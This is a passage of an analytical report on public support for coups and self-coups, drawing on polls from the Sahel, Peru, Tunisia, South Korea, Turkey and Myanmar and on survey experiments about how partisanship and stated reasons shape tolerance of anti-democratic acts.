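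Polls by ORB International, a British research firm, suggest Niger was more divided. The firm's Quintin Jepson reports that in July 2023, the month of the coup, 60% of Nigeriens thought the country was heading in the right direction. In Burkina Faso, 88% had said "the wrong direction" a month before the January 2022 coup. If the 78% figure held for all Nigeriens, at least 38% of them must have been content with the country's direction and yet glad, a few weeks later, that soldiers had deposed the president. Some people surely felt both ways, but 38% seems high.

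Opponents of the coup also clashed with security forces in the first days, before the celebrations began. A week after the coup, *Fact Sheet* (2023) by ACLED, an organisation that tracks political violence, reported that a large part of the population still supported Bazoum and that some were preparing mass demonstrations.

Yet ORB also found that 70% of Nigeriens had preferred army rule in the months before the coup, and that 81% considered the army effective at meeting people's needs, while 59% said the same of the government. In the firm's latest poll, 81% supported having elected leaders. If the same people answered both questions, at least 51% wanted both army rule and elected leaders. These answers seem to reflect general approval of two respected institutions more than a considered choice between them. They also make the 70% a poor guide to how many people wanted this coup. Afrobarometer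 had found only 50% approval of army rule in Niger the year before.

Anja Osei and Matthew Sabbi ran a telephone survey in Niger and Gabon that asked what people expected of a return to civilian rule and whether they believed the new rulers' claims. In *Beyond the façade of popular support?*, Osei and Sabbi (2024) note that pictures of cheering crowds are common but good data on public opinion are scarce. They also warn against treating all the recent coups as one movement. The juntas in the Sahel built their appeal on hostility to France, while those in Gabon and Guinea concentrated on domestic politics.

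### Burkina Faso, and UNDP's survey of five countries

Burkina Faso's two coups came so close together that the date of each poll matters. ORB polled people before both coups and found that they despaired about the country's direction and that 68% preferred army rule. This makes it plausible that many people welcomed Damiba, but ORB did not ask about him.

Afrobarometer's figure of 70% approval for army rule in 2022 mixes answers given under two juntas, because Traoré's coup came during the interviews. *Coups and social trust* (2024) uses this timing to study whether a coup changes how much people trust one another. It starts from the idea that a violent contest between elites leaves citizens unsure whether the state will protect them. People can feel both relief and alarm about the same coup, but trust between neighbours does not measure support for Traoré.

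The United Nations Development Programme asked about an actual takeover in the survey for *Democracy, Not Military Coups, Is Our Preferred Path* (2023). Interviewers telephoned 1,000 people in each of eight countries. Soldiers had recently taken power in five of them (Burkina Faso, Chad, Guinea, Mali and Sudan), and the other three were the Gambia, Ghana and Tanzania. The survey did not include Niger. In the five coup countries, 70% of respondents lived in towns. Interviewers in Burkina Faso asked about Damiba's takeover, so the answers do not measure support for Traoré.

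The Strategist's *Democracy on the brink in Africa* reports that 47% of respondents in the five coup countries thought the change of government would have a positive effect, while 35% thought the effect would be negative. That level of support is far below the levels in the Mali-Mètre. UNDP found respondents in Chad, Guinea and Mali especially positive, so opinion in the other two coup countries was less favourable than the average. Perhaps more surprisingly, only 37% of respondents in the three comparison countries expected good results from the latest election, and 41% expected bad ones.

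People in the coup countries were also more hopeful, with 49% saying they were excited about their country's direction, compared with 25% in the other group. But they also picked more negative words than the other group to describe how they had felt at the time. UNDP calls the optimism "ephemeral", because people reported different feelings when asked about the present. This is weaker evidence than a repeated survey would provide, since respondents had to remember their earlier mood. But in Guinea and Burkina Faso, crowds did turn against leaders they had cheered less than a year before.

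Just over half of people in the coup countries said democracy was preferable to any other kind of government, compared with more than two-thirds in the other countries. Another 17% thought a non-democratic government could sometimes be preferable, and 20% said the type of government did not matter. UNDP concludes that support for coup leaders may be a reaction against the status quo more than an endorsement of military rule. The reasons people gave for backing a takeover fit this conclusion, with 44% choosing "time for change", 21% security and 15% better governance.

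UNDP's totals show that 49% were excited and slightly more than half preferred democracy, but not how many people were in both groups. The groups could in principle overlap very little, but some overlap is likely because Africans who would accept a takeover prefer democracy about as often as everyone else does.

Most respondents in both groups of countries had very little trust in military rulers turning themselves into civilian governors, according to The EastAfrican's *Africa's newest problem is ironically old* (2023). Some who welcomed a coup may therefore have wanted the old government gone without expecting the officers to govern well afterwards.

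### After the attacks of 2026

The juntas had promised security above all, so a military setback should be the hardest test of their support. Mali's test began in the second half of 2025, when jihadist attacks disrupted the main transport routes and fuel deliveries. The IMF's *Mali Second Review Under the Staff Monitored Program* (2026) reports that intermittent shortages continued even after the situation improved.

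Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Mali-Mètre 2026* (2026), based on interviews in 11 cities, found that support for Goïta remained high through that stage. Many respondents thought security had improved, though they worried about shortages of electricity, fuel and water. The foundation considers the answer on security remarkable, given how tense the country was. Fear may explain it, or people in the surveyed cities may not yet have seen much of the fighting.

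At the end of April 2026, after interviews for the 2026 survey had finished, armed groups launched coordinated attacks across Mali and killed the defence minister, General Sadio Camara. The offensive reached Bamako, and Goïta took over the defence ministry himself. The survey therefore measured opinion just before the crisis and is not evidence that Malians stayed loyal through it.

Support could have risen or fallen since then. Keïta lost much of his as the insurgency spread, and voters elsewhere in Africa tend to punish ruling parties after attacks. A junta that blames foreign enemies can more easily use a defeat to rally people behind it. But Goïta would find that harder now than in 2021, because the French soldiers and UN peacekeepers have left and his Russian partners are fighting alongside the army.

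Niger has also become less safe under its junta. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou writes in The Conversation that civilian and military casualties approached 2,000 in 2025, and that attacks reached Niamey in January and June 2026. He argues that coups can attract broad support at first and lose it when the new rulers fail to deliver. His evidence of lost support comes from the army. In 2025, soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, and captured the senior officers sent to negotiate. Frontline troops took part in the failed coup of 29 August 2026. The soldiers' discontent doesn't show what the public thinks, and civilians have few safe ways to show whether they share it in a country where Tchiani has dissolved the political parties.

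## Why did Peruvians and Tunisians applaud a self-coup while South Koreans stopped one?

Alberto Fujimori of Peru and Kais Saied of Tunisia seem to have been more popular than the parliaments they closed, and both acted during crises that people felt directly. Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea was deeply unpopular and cited a threat that few people saw. He also failed to keep legislators out of the National Assembly, so they were able to vote down his decree within hours.

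The presidents of Peru, Tunisia and South Korea were elected, unlike the officers who rule the Sahel, but they too presented their seizures of power as temporary custody. Fujimori promised a plebiscite on constitutional reforms, Saied froze parliament for 30 days, and Yoon said he would return the country to normal as soon as possible.

### Peru, April 1992

Fujimori took office in 1990, a year when annual inflation was above 7,600% and political violence killed 3,452 people. By 1992 he had controlled inflation but not the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path. Just before the self-coup, 49% of people polled in Lima by Apoyo said terrorism was the country's main problem (Pérez Crespo 2010, *Democracia autoritaria*).

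President Alberto Fujimori's party held only 46 of the 242 seats in Peru's Congress, which had overturned most of his security decrees. On 5 April 1992 he suspended the constitution and dissolved Congress. In a televised speech he accused it of blocking reforms and hampering the fight against terrorism and drug trafficking (Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, *Impact of the April 1992 Coup*, 1994). The army declared its support the next day. The authorities put the heads of both chambers under house arrest, and soldiers took over radio stations, including one that had broadcast a call for civil disobedience.

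Deposed legislators swore in a vice-president, Máximo San Román, as the lawful president. But neither the army nor most of the public backed him, according to Wikipedia's *1992 Peruvian coup d'état*, and there was little early resistance to the coup.

Within 48 hours, Apoyo found that 71% of people in Lima approved of closing Congress, according to Infobae's *30 years of Alberto Fujimori's self-coup* (2022). Pérez Crespo reports 80% approval in a national Apoyo poll published on 11 April, but gives no sample sizes. Fujimori's own approval in Lima rose from 53% in March to 81%. Soldiers in newsrooms may have made some people cautious with pollsters. Still, 33% were willing to call the new regime dictatorial, while 51% called it democratic.

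The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* cites a poll in which 90% of Peruvians favoured a return to constitutional rule. If that figure and the 80% approval for closing Congress are both right, at least 70% of Peruvians held both views. They got a new Congress, but it did what Fujimori wanted. His approval was still above 60% after a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993), and he stayed in office until 2000.

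### Tunisia, July 2021

Saied, a constitutional scholar with no party, won the 2019 presidential run-off with about 73% of the vote. In July 2021 Tunisia was in a deadly Covid wave, and less than 7% of the population had received a vaccine. On 25 July Saied dismissed the prime minister, froze parliament and lifted its members' immunity from prosecution. He said he was acting to "restore social peace and save the state", as quoted in The National's *Kais Saied's narrow window of opportunity* (2021).

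Kais Saied relied on Article 80, the constitution's emergency clause. But that article required him to consult the prime minister, whom he had just sacked, and the speaker of parliament, whom he had just shut out, as the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies' *Tunisia from the July Revolution to the Constitution Referendum* points out. A constitutional court was supposed to rule after 30 days on whether the emergency should continue, but Tunisia had never set one up.

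Crowds celebrated in the streets that night. Soldiers blocked the parliament building and turned away the speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, when he tried to enter. The civil society groups that usually protested quickly stayed silent, according to The Independent's *Poll shows strong support for Tunisian president despite turmoil*. The article also reports the first poll on Saied's measures, in which Emrhod Consulting surveyed 900 people and found 87% in favour and 3% against. Zoja (2021) writes in *Saïed had Carefully Paved the Way for the Suspension of Democracy* that Emrhod polled in all 24 governorates between 26 and 28 July for a television channel and a business website. Zoja also reports that 42% of respondents were worried about the country's future, so many of Saied's supporters must have been uneasy.

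Saied extended the 30-day emergency indefinitely in August, announced in September that he would rule by decree, and later replaced the constitution with one that greatly expanded his powers. The National (2021) reported that satisfaction with him had fallen ten points to 72% by November 2021 in Emrhod's monthly poll of 1,000 people.

Approval therefore outlasted the original deadline by some months, but it is harder to tell whether it lasted for years. Only about 30% of voters took part in the July 2022 referendum on Saied's constitution, and about 11% in the first round of that December's parliamentary election. He won a second term in 2024 with about 90% of the vote, but turnout was below 30% and several of his would-be rivals were in prison. Some people stayed away because they had lost faith in him, and others because the opposition called a boycott or the result looked certain. Polls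 from these years are also less trustworthy than Emrhod's first one. A decree of September 2022 made spreading "false news" punishable by up to five years in prison, which gave critics good reason to be guarded with phone pollsters.

### South Korea, December 2024

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law on television. He called the National Assembly, where the opposition had a majority, "a den of criminals" and said he was protecting the constitutional order from pro-North Korean "anti-state forces". The speech closely resembled the government's statement on martial law in May 1980, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* (2024). A military proclamation then suspended all political activity and put the media under army control. In *Rethinking South Korea's Failed Martial Law Declaration* (2025), the political scientist Stephan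 Haggard sees elements of a classic coup in Yoon's use of soldiers. But it was an attempted self-coup, because Yoon was the sitting president.

The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed an appeal for citizens to come to the Assembly, and one of the main union federations called an indefinite general strike, as Reason reported. Unarmed citizens and parliamentary staff confronted the troops. The speaker climbed a wall to get in. Just after 1:00 a.m., the Assembly voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution required President Yoon to comply, and he gave in at about 4:30 a.m.

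Realmeter's automated telephone poll later that day got responses from 504 adults, fewer than one in twenty of those contacted. Of these, 73.6% wanted the Assembly to impeach Yoon, 24.0% did not, and 69.5% said he had committed rebellion (The Asia Business Daily's *73.6% Support Impeachment of President Yoon*). Gallup Korea, which used human interviewers and had a better response rate, got almost the same result a week later. Of 1,002 adults, 75% supported impeachment and 21% opposed it, and Yoon's approval was down to 11% (The Korea Times' *Yoon's approval rating sinks to all-time low of 11%* (2024)).

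The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85 (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. Lee won the election that followed. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence against Yoon for offences that included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). He has also appealed against a life sentence for leading an insurrection, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

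South Koreans were less united than the December polls suggest. The Asia Business Daily reported that opposition to impeachment in Gallup Korea polls rose to 32% in January and 37% in March (*Gallup "Yoon, 58% Support Impeachment vs 37% Oppose"*). The Diplomat's *As Impeachment Verdict Nears, Yoon's Public Support Remains Dismal* (2025) attributes Yoon's partial recovery in some polls partly to distrust of the opposition parties. But people could oppose impeachment without approving of martial law. In a February 2025 survey of 1,636 voters, supporters of both main parties basically rejected undemocratic methods, according to *Partisan polarization, populist attitudes, and anti-democratic behaviors* (Kang and Kim, 2026).

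### What could explain the difference

| | Peru 1992 | Tunisia 2021 | South Korea 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis people could feel | Guerrilla war, recent hyperinflation | Covid deaths, weak economy | None that most people recognised |
| Contempt for parliament | Very high | High | High |
| President's standing beforehand | 53% approval in Lima | 73% of the 2019 run-off vote | 19% approval |
| End of last dictatorship | 1980 | 2011 | 1987 |
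| Opponents' response | Rival president, without army or crowds | Soldiers turned the speaker away | Assembly voted within three hours |
| First poll | 71% for closing Congress | 87% for the president's measures | 74% for impeachment |

Contempt for parliament is the weakest explanation, because all three countries had it. It may be necessary for a popular self-coup, but it is clearly not enough. In a May 1992 Apoyo poll in Lima, 87% of respondents had a bad opinion of most or all members of Congress. A wedding cook near Tunis told The Independent that MPs "just steal our money". South Koreans have also long trusted the National Assembly less than most other institutions, but they defended it.

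In Peru, Fujimori had also encouraged that contempt by attacking Congress for months. Palmer argues in *Perú 1992* that he planned the self-coup carefully and weighed its drawbacks. By December 1991, 67% of people in Lima thought Congress was doing badly against the guerrillas, while 58% thought Fujimori was doing well. Yoon attacked his legislature too, but few people were listening to him by the time he did.

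Whether people already felt they were in a crisis explains all three cases better. People in Lima knew about the car bombs without Fujimori telling them. South Koreans had lived with the threat from the North for decades, and on 3 December nothing visible had changed. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the public saw Yoon's reasons as frustration with a hostile Assembly. Courts have since convicted Yoon of sending drones over Pyongyang two months earlier to provoke North Korea and create a pretext. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court set his sentence in that case at 23 years (Xinhua, *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years*, 2026). If the courts are right, Yoon knew that he lacked a crisis people would recognise.

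Pérez Crespo makes a similar argument about Peru over time. When commandos freed hostages from the Japanese ambassador's residence in 1997, Fujimori's approval reached 67% but soon fell again, and 57% of people in Lima thought he was exploiting the rescue. By then terrorism was no longer a national emergency, and people wanted jobs. But Fujimori had also been in power for seven years, so they may have been tired of him.

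Leaders' popularity before the seizure also fits the pattern. Fujimori's approval was 53% in March, before the self-coup, while Yoon's was 19% before his declaration. Fujimori's later 81% was partly a result of the self-coup, so it cannot explain why people welcomed it. Gallup Korea happened to be interviewing when Yoon made his declaration, and his already low approval fell only to 13% (The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Approval Rating Plummets*).

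The effects of popularity and crisis are hard to separate, because a president people trust can more easily convince them that a danger is real. South Korean surveys suggest that respondents' politics influenced their answers. In *Delegating away Democracy?*, Park and Sato (2025) report that supporters of Yoon's party who were happy with the economy were especially likely to endorse martial law.

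### Does memory of dictatorship protect a country?

Many South Koreans think the memory of military rule protected their democracy. Soldiers enforcing martial law killed at least 166 protesters in the city of Gwangju in May 1980. Jang (2025), in *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*, writes that schools teach every child about the killings, and that the citizens, soldiers and legislators who resisted Yoon had all learned the same lesson. Prospect's *How ordinary people stopped a coup in South Korea* (2025) also credits the country's bloody history. When the unions called a strike on the night Yoon declared martial law, they invoked the coups of 1961 and 1979.

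Peruvians and Tunisians applauded even though they had lived under dictatorship more recently than South Koreans had. Peru's 12 years of military rule ended 12 years before Fujimori closed Congress, and Tunisians overthrew a dictator ten years before Saied's self-coup. South Korea's dictatorship had ended 37 years before its attempted self-coup. Tunisians had also become more open to one-man rule. The share who rejected a strongman fell from nearly 80% in 2013 to 39% in 2020, according to Good Authority's *Do Tunisians still want democracy?*.

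*Populism, Ideology, and the Endorsement of Martial Law* (Park and Jung, 2026) reports that older South Koreans were more likely than the young to justify martial law as a response to a domineering opposition, based on an online survey of 1,514 people in January 2025. Similarly, Realmeter's December poll found that 57% of people aged 70 and over supported impeachment, well below the national figure. If memory worked mainly through personal experience, older people should have been the most hostile to martial law, but many of the oldest remember the dictatorship as a time of rapid growth as well as repression.

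Memory may still matter if it concerns the same kind of act. Soldiers enforcing martial law reminded South Koreans directly of Gwangju. Tunisia's dictator had relied mainly on the police, and many Tunisians admired the army for not saving him in 2011, so soldiers outside parliament did not have the same meaning for them. This would also explain why learning about a massacre at school could matter more than having lived under the government responsible. This is only a plausible reading, and none of these surveys tests it.

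### The first few hours

South Korea's legislators had a lawful way to stop the president and reached the chamber in time to use it. Peru's Congress tried to remove Fujimori, but he had already detained its leaders. Tunisia did not have the court that might have stopped Saied.

Yeo and Foreman (2026) emphasise South Korea's independent courts, while Jang credits citizens, not courts, with saving the constitutional order. Jang is right about the first six hours, when no court had time to rule. The courts mattered in the following months, when they removed Yoon and put him on trial.

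The soldiers' restraint was probably just as important. Yoon had personally told commanders to block the vote, but the troops did not use lethal force, and Haggard notes that some officers doubted their orders were legal. Tunisian soldiers, by contrast, obeyed Saied's orders. Grewal (2024), in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, argues that weak armies with a habit of staying out of politics are the most likely to help a president, because they see refusing his orders as political interference. One Tunisian general told Grewal that calling Saied's orders unconstitutional would have been an intervention in politics.

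Speed is a better explanation for Yoon's failure than for the public's disapproval of him. It also makes the polls hard to compare. Apoyo and Emrhod interviewed Peruvians and Tunisians while their presidents held power and their parliaments were shut. Realmeter interviewed South Koreans after Yoon had lost, when condemning him was safe. If troops had kept the Assembly closed for a week, a poll might have found more support for him, whether sincere or not.

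### Turkey and Myanmar

Many people also reject soldiers who claim to be rescuing democracy. On the night of 15 July 2016, a faction of the Turkish army blocked bridges in Istanbul, bombed parliament and forced a newsreader on state television to read a statement. The statement accused the government of destroying the secular, democratic order and promised a new constitution. The plotters were appealing to the army's long-standing claim to be the guardian of the secular state.

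President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke on a news channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets. Huge numbers did, and mosques broadcast his appeal from their loudspeakers. Every party in parliament condemned the coup, including those that considered Erdoğan an autocrat. Most of the army stayed out of it, and by morning it had collapsed. About 250 people had died, not counting the plotters. Although the public had stopped the coup, Erdoğan then ruled under a state of emergency for two years and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees.

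Myanmar's army justified its coup by claiming that the last election had been stolen. In November 2020 Aung San Suu Kyi's party won 396 of the 476 contested seats in the national parliament, and the army's allies won 33. The army said it had found millions of errors in the voter lists. The election commission rejected the claim, and independent observers found no fraud that could have changed the result. On 1 February 2021, hours before the new parliament was due to meet, soldiers arrested Suu Kyi. The army declared a one-year emergency and promised a fair election afterwards.

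Most citizens appear to have rejected the fraud claim, though no national poll settles the matter. The size of the victory is strong indirect evidence, since most voters had backed the winning party and had no reason to find its landslide suspicious. Duplicate names on the voter list did not show that anyone had voted twice, and polling staff had marked voters' fingers with ink. The army was also a poor judge of the election, because its own allies had lost and it had ruled the country for most of the half-century before 2011.

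People in Yangon banged pots and pans the next evening, an old custom for driving out evil spirits. Doctors and civil servants went on strike, and within a week crowds filled the cities. Public rejection was as plain as in South Korea, but the army did not give way, and its soldiers were willing to shoot. They had killed hundreds of protesters by the end of March, and civil war followed. The promised election did not begin until December 2025, by which time the authorities had dissolved Suu Kyi's party.

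In all five countries, the public mostly sided with the institution that had stronger popular backing. In Peru and Tunisia that was the president. In South Korea it was the opposition-led Assembly, which voters had elected eight months earlier, and in Turkey and Myanmar it was the elected government. Five cases can suggest which conditions matter, but they cannot prove it. It is easy to fit a pattern to outcomes that are already known, and the countries differ in wealth, history and much else, so there are more possible explanations than cases.

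### How many people would let a president close the legislature?

Surveys across many countries avoid choosing cases by their outcome, though they measure only whether people would tolerate a seizure of power under certain conditions. Since 2010 the AmericasBarometer has asked whether a president is justified in closing the legislature and governing without it when the country faces "very difficult times".

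In 2021, 30.4% of people across 18 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean said a president could be justified in closing the legislature, according to *Spotlight on Tolerance for Executive Coups in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Dunsizer, 2022). The figure was 10.7% in Uruguay, 44.6% in Peru and 50.8% in El Salvador, the only country where it exceeded half. Yet Salvadorans' support for democracy and satisfaction with it were the second highest in the region that year, after Uruguay's, according to Oxford Political Review's *Back by Popular Demand* (2023). Their popular president, Nayib Bukele, had no need to close the legislature because his party had won control of it that February.

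People in the region have become more tolerant of self-coups and less tolerant of military coups. The share who would let a president close the legislature rose from 14.4% in 2010 to 23.8% in 2018/19 and 30.4% in 2021. LAPOP's change of interviewing method may account for part of the last increase, but the trend had begun years earlier. NORC's *Analysis of Trends in Democratic Attitudes* (2023) reports that support for centralising power in the executive rose in the aftermath of the pandemic, a crisis everyone had felt.

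Opinion moved the same way in the United States. Between 2010 and 2017, the share of Americans who would justify a military coup fell, while the share who would let the president close Congress rose from 9% to nearly 15%, according to Good Authority. Under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, people in the president's party were more willing to let him close Congress.

Peru gives some idea of how well such answers predict what people will accept. President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress in September 2019, and the dissolution stood. LAPOP suggested that high public tolerance for such a move helped explain why he took the risk. In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he too was dissolving Congress. Congress was even less popular than he was, but his approval was only around 30%, and the army refused to back him. Congress removed him within about two hours, and his own police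 escort took him to a police station.

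## Does the stated reason persuade people, or do they back their own side?

People mostly back their own side. Researchers have described the same undemocratic act to thousands of people while varying the reason given for it. A claim to be saving democracy hardly raised support, but saying that the respondent's own party was responsible raised it a good deal. People did grow more tolerant when the reason given was that the other side had broken the rules first.

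Polls taken around real seizures of power can't show whether the stated reason persuaded people or they were backing their own side. Nearly all the Egyptians who had voted for Ahmed Shafiq backed Morsi's removal, but they might have done so whatever reason the army gave. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning which reason each person reads.

### One law, three reasons

*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the days before the 2024 presidential election, 3,008 Americans read a short mock news article about a new state law. The law allowed the secretary of state, the official who oversees elections, to appoint special commissioners wherever fraud was suspected and to order new elections on any evidence of wrongdoing. Some readers learned that Democrats had passed the law and others that Republicans had.

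The article also gave one of three responses from the party's spokesperson. In one, the party declined to comment. In another, it called the law a victory for democracy and pointed to its firm majority. In the third, it said the law would stop the rival party from organising election fraud. Every version of the article quoted a politician from the other party and a non-partisan group, both attacking the law.

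Readers then chose one of five answers, from "definitely oppose" to "definitely support", which Bor and Mazepus scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Support was 0.10 higher when the reader's own party had passed the law, equivalent to four in ten people moving up one step. The appeal to the majority added 0.004 and the warning about rivals added 0.01, and chance could easily explain both. The sample was large enough that a true effect above about 0.04 is unlikely for either reason.

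Many readers had not taken in the reason. Afterwards, 56% could say which party had passed the law and 59% could pick the right reason from three options. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so only about four in ten may have remembered the reason.

The experiment also has a weakness that Bor and Mazepus do not discuss. The final question asked every group about "the new bill passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people who had read that the party declined to comment were told of a respectable purpose. The result shows that a claim about democracy adds almost nothing to a law already presented as a measure against fraud, but people might react differently to a power grab with no explanation.

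In a second experiment, between December 2024 and February 2025, Bor and Mazepus had 2,000 Poles read an article about a party changing the rules of the national broadcasting council to gain control of public media. The article named either the party the reader liked most or the one they liked least. To make sure readers paid attention, Bor and Mazepus asked them to identify the party and the reason it gave before giving an opinion, and anyone who got either wrong had to read the article again. The first time, 43% got both right, and 73% did after the second reading.

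| Change in support, on a scale from 0 to 1 | All Americans | Attentive Americans | All Poles | Poles reading about their favourite party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own party did it | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | n/a |
| "We have a majority" | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| "Our rivals threaten democracy" | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The figures for attentive Americans need some caution because Bor and Mazepus selected these people by what they remembered after reading. People who remember an accusation may differ from people who remember a refusal to comment, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. The Polish figures don't have this problem because they include all respondents, whether or not they passed the check.

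In Poland, the warning about rivals had a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance, while the effect of party was five times as large. Party mattered more there than in the United States partly because the Polish experiment compared people's favourite party with their least favourite. The American experiment had only two parties and pushed people with no preference to choose between them.

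The reasons persuaded only the party's own supporters, and Poles reading about the party they liked least were unmoved by any of them. Bor and Mazepus had not planned to test this difference and had doubted they could afford a sample large enough to measure it precisely, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a justification mainly reassures people already inclined to agree. Polish readers may also have found the warning easier to believe because they had seen something like it. The Law and Justice party had turned public television into its mouthpiece after 2015, and the next government's attempts to undo this were controversial too.

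In other experiments, which Bor and Mazepus cite, British and Spanish participants did become more willing to expand executive power or curb the courts when a politician appealed to the majority. The results may differ because Bor and Mazepus quoted opponents in every version of their article, which most earlier experiments had not done. Other research suggests that politicians' excuses become less persuasive once someone questions their motives. A president in a country with a free press will quickly face such critics, but a junta that has closed the newspapers may not, so Bor and Mazepus's results could understate how well the junta's reasons work.

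### Whose side is the army on?

Other experiments also show a double standard. Using invented scenarios, Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, found a large gap between Americans' support for democratic norms when their own party was in power and when it was not. A later study, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Americans more tolerant of anti-democratic actions*, found that both Democrats and Republicans tolerate more anti-democratic behavior when their party holds the White House.

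Loyalty seems to affect people's answers even when the story names no party they know. In mid-2020, Albertus and Grossman (2021), in *The Americas*, surveyed about 4,400 people online in each of four countries: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States. Participants imagined living in another country, where the supreme court kept striking down the president's measures. The president responded by adding seats and filling them with friendly judges, a move known as court packing. He gave one of three reasons:

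- The current judges were ideologically biased and endangered the country's core values.
- Voters had given him a mandate to appoint judges who would serve the majority.
- The opposition had loosened the nomination process when it was in power and used it to appoint its own sympathisers.

The reason people read made little difference to their answers. Support for packing the court was about 12% in Argentina, 18% in Mexico and between 22% and 25% in Brazil and the United States. Support differed far more between those who backed their country's real president and those who opposed him. About 40% of those who had voted for Jair Bolsonaro or Donald Trump approved, compared with roughly 10% of other Brazilians and 15% of other Americans.

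This gap doesn't measure party loyalty alone, because the president in the story was fictional and foreign. Albertus and Grossman suspect that some people pictured their own leader in his place, while others tolerate such behaviour from anyone and voted for Bolsonaro or Trump partly for that reason.

Another story, designed to test whether legal cover helps, described a president who fired career officials for refusing his orders. He either changed the law that protected them, ignored it, or broke a long-standing custom. Only 11% supported the purge overall, and the method hardly mattered to people who had not voted for their country's president. In the version about environmental officials, those who had voted for their president in Brazil, Mexico and the United States were about six points more forgiving of a broken custom than of a broken law, though this difference was barely distinguishable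 from chance. A leader who cites a constitutional article to justify a seizure, as Saied did, may therefore gain less support from it than he hopes.

A colonel who seizes power usually has no party, so his natural supporters are the people who disliked the leader he removed, as in Egypt. An experiment in Japan suggests that people judge soldiers much as they judge politicians, by whether they like what the soldiers do.

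Kato, Oshida and colleagues (2026) recruited 901 people through a crowdsourcing website in January 2025 for *Personal Values or a Democratic Value?*. Participants read a story about Japanese troops supplying American forces in an African conflict. Fighters threw explosives into the Japanese base, which harmed nobody or killed two soldiers, depending on the version, and the prime minister ordered the mission to continue. The troops obeyed in half the versions, while in the other half their commander judged the risk too high and stopped the mission on his own authority. Participants then rated their trust in the armed forces and in the prime minister from 1 to 7.

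The commander's disobedience lowered trust in the armed forces among right-wing participants and raised it among left-wing ones, who tend to oppose military missions abroad. If people cared mainly about civilian control of the army, trust should have fallen across the political spectrum. Trust in the prime minister also fell, especially among moderate and right-wing participants, even though the army had defied his order.

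An earlier Japanese experiment had found that disobedience always reduced trust in the armed forces. Kato and colleagues argue that its stories gave people other reasons to disapprove. In one, the troops joined a battle, which Japan's postwar forces have never done. They acknowledge that their own story is a mild case, since refusing to continue a mission is far less serious than removing a government. Their experiment also never varied the commander's reason. But the result is worrying for elected leaders, because even Japanese voters, who have long been wary of the military, did not put obedience to the prime minister above their politics.

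### "They did it first"

Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, found that people do change their minds about anti-democratic behavior when they learn that the other side has done something similar before. In July 2023, 1,500 Americans read stories about politicians bending or breaking democratic rules, with no party named. For each story, a random half of the readers also learned that the other side had done something similar.

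| Act | "Justified": act alone | "Justified": other side broke rules first | "Democratic": act alone | "Democratic": other side broke rules first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawing electoral districts to win more seats | 24% | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| Packing the courts | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |

A fourth story, about a governor banning rallies by groups at the other political extreme, raised the share who called the ban justified by four to five points. None of these acts won over a majority. Still, 13 points is a large rise for one added clause, and people became more likely to call the acts democratic as well as justified.

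The effect was often strongest among independents. They were 13 points more likely to call court packing justified once they knew that the other side had done it, and 14 points more likely to call a ban on far-left rallies justified. Democrats and Republicans showed no significant change in either case. Independents had started out more disapproving than partisans, and learning of an earlier violation brought them roughly level, so this justification can persuade people who have no party loyalty.

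The effect was weaker in Colombia and Peru than in the United States. Lupu and colleagues repeated the experiment in December 2023 with about 1,000 people in each of the two countries, where few people identify with a party. Participants made two judgements about each of three acts, giving six comparisons per country. Among people without a party, three of the six were statistically significant in Colombia and one in Peru, even with a lenient test for increases only. Lupu and colleagues suggest that Americans are more used to politicians making such excuses because two parties face each other year after year.

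When asked, many Latin Americans agree that politicians they support may act "at the margin of the law" if the other side does. The 2023 AmericasBarometer put this question to people in 15 countries. Agreement ranged from 28% in Colombia to 60% in El Salvador and exceeded half in seven countries. In ten of the 15, people who identified with a party and people who didn't gave similar answers.

Lupu and colleagues suggest that people may excuse an offence that follows an earlier one because they want to punish the first offender, cancel an unfair advantage or deter the next offence. They also raise the possibility that many people have only a vague idea of what democracy forbids, and may conclude that packing courts is normal when they learn that both sides do it.

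The difference matters for coups because a president who rigs an election has not carried out a coup, so a colonel can't present his takeover as normal behaviour that both sides engage in. If the experiment mostly measured people's sense of what is normal, we can learn little from it about support for the colonel. If people want to punish cheating and restore balance, he could gain a good deal of support when the president really has cheated. Yekple and Mitkov think African coups draw support in this second way. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a disputed constitutional referendum to obtain a third term, and many people believe this won support for the officers who deposed him in 2021, although the officers cited corruption and poverty.

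### Why an accusation beats a slogan

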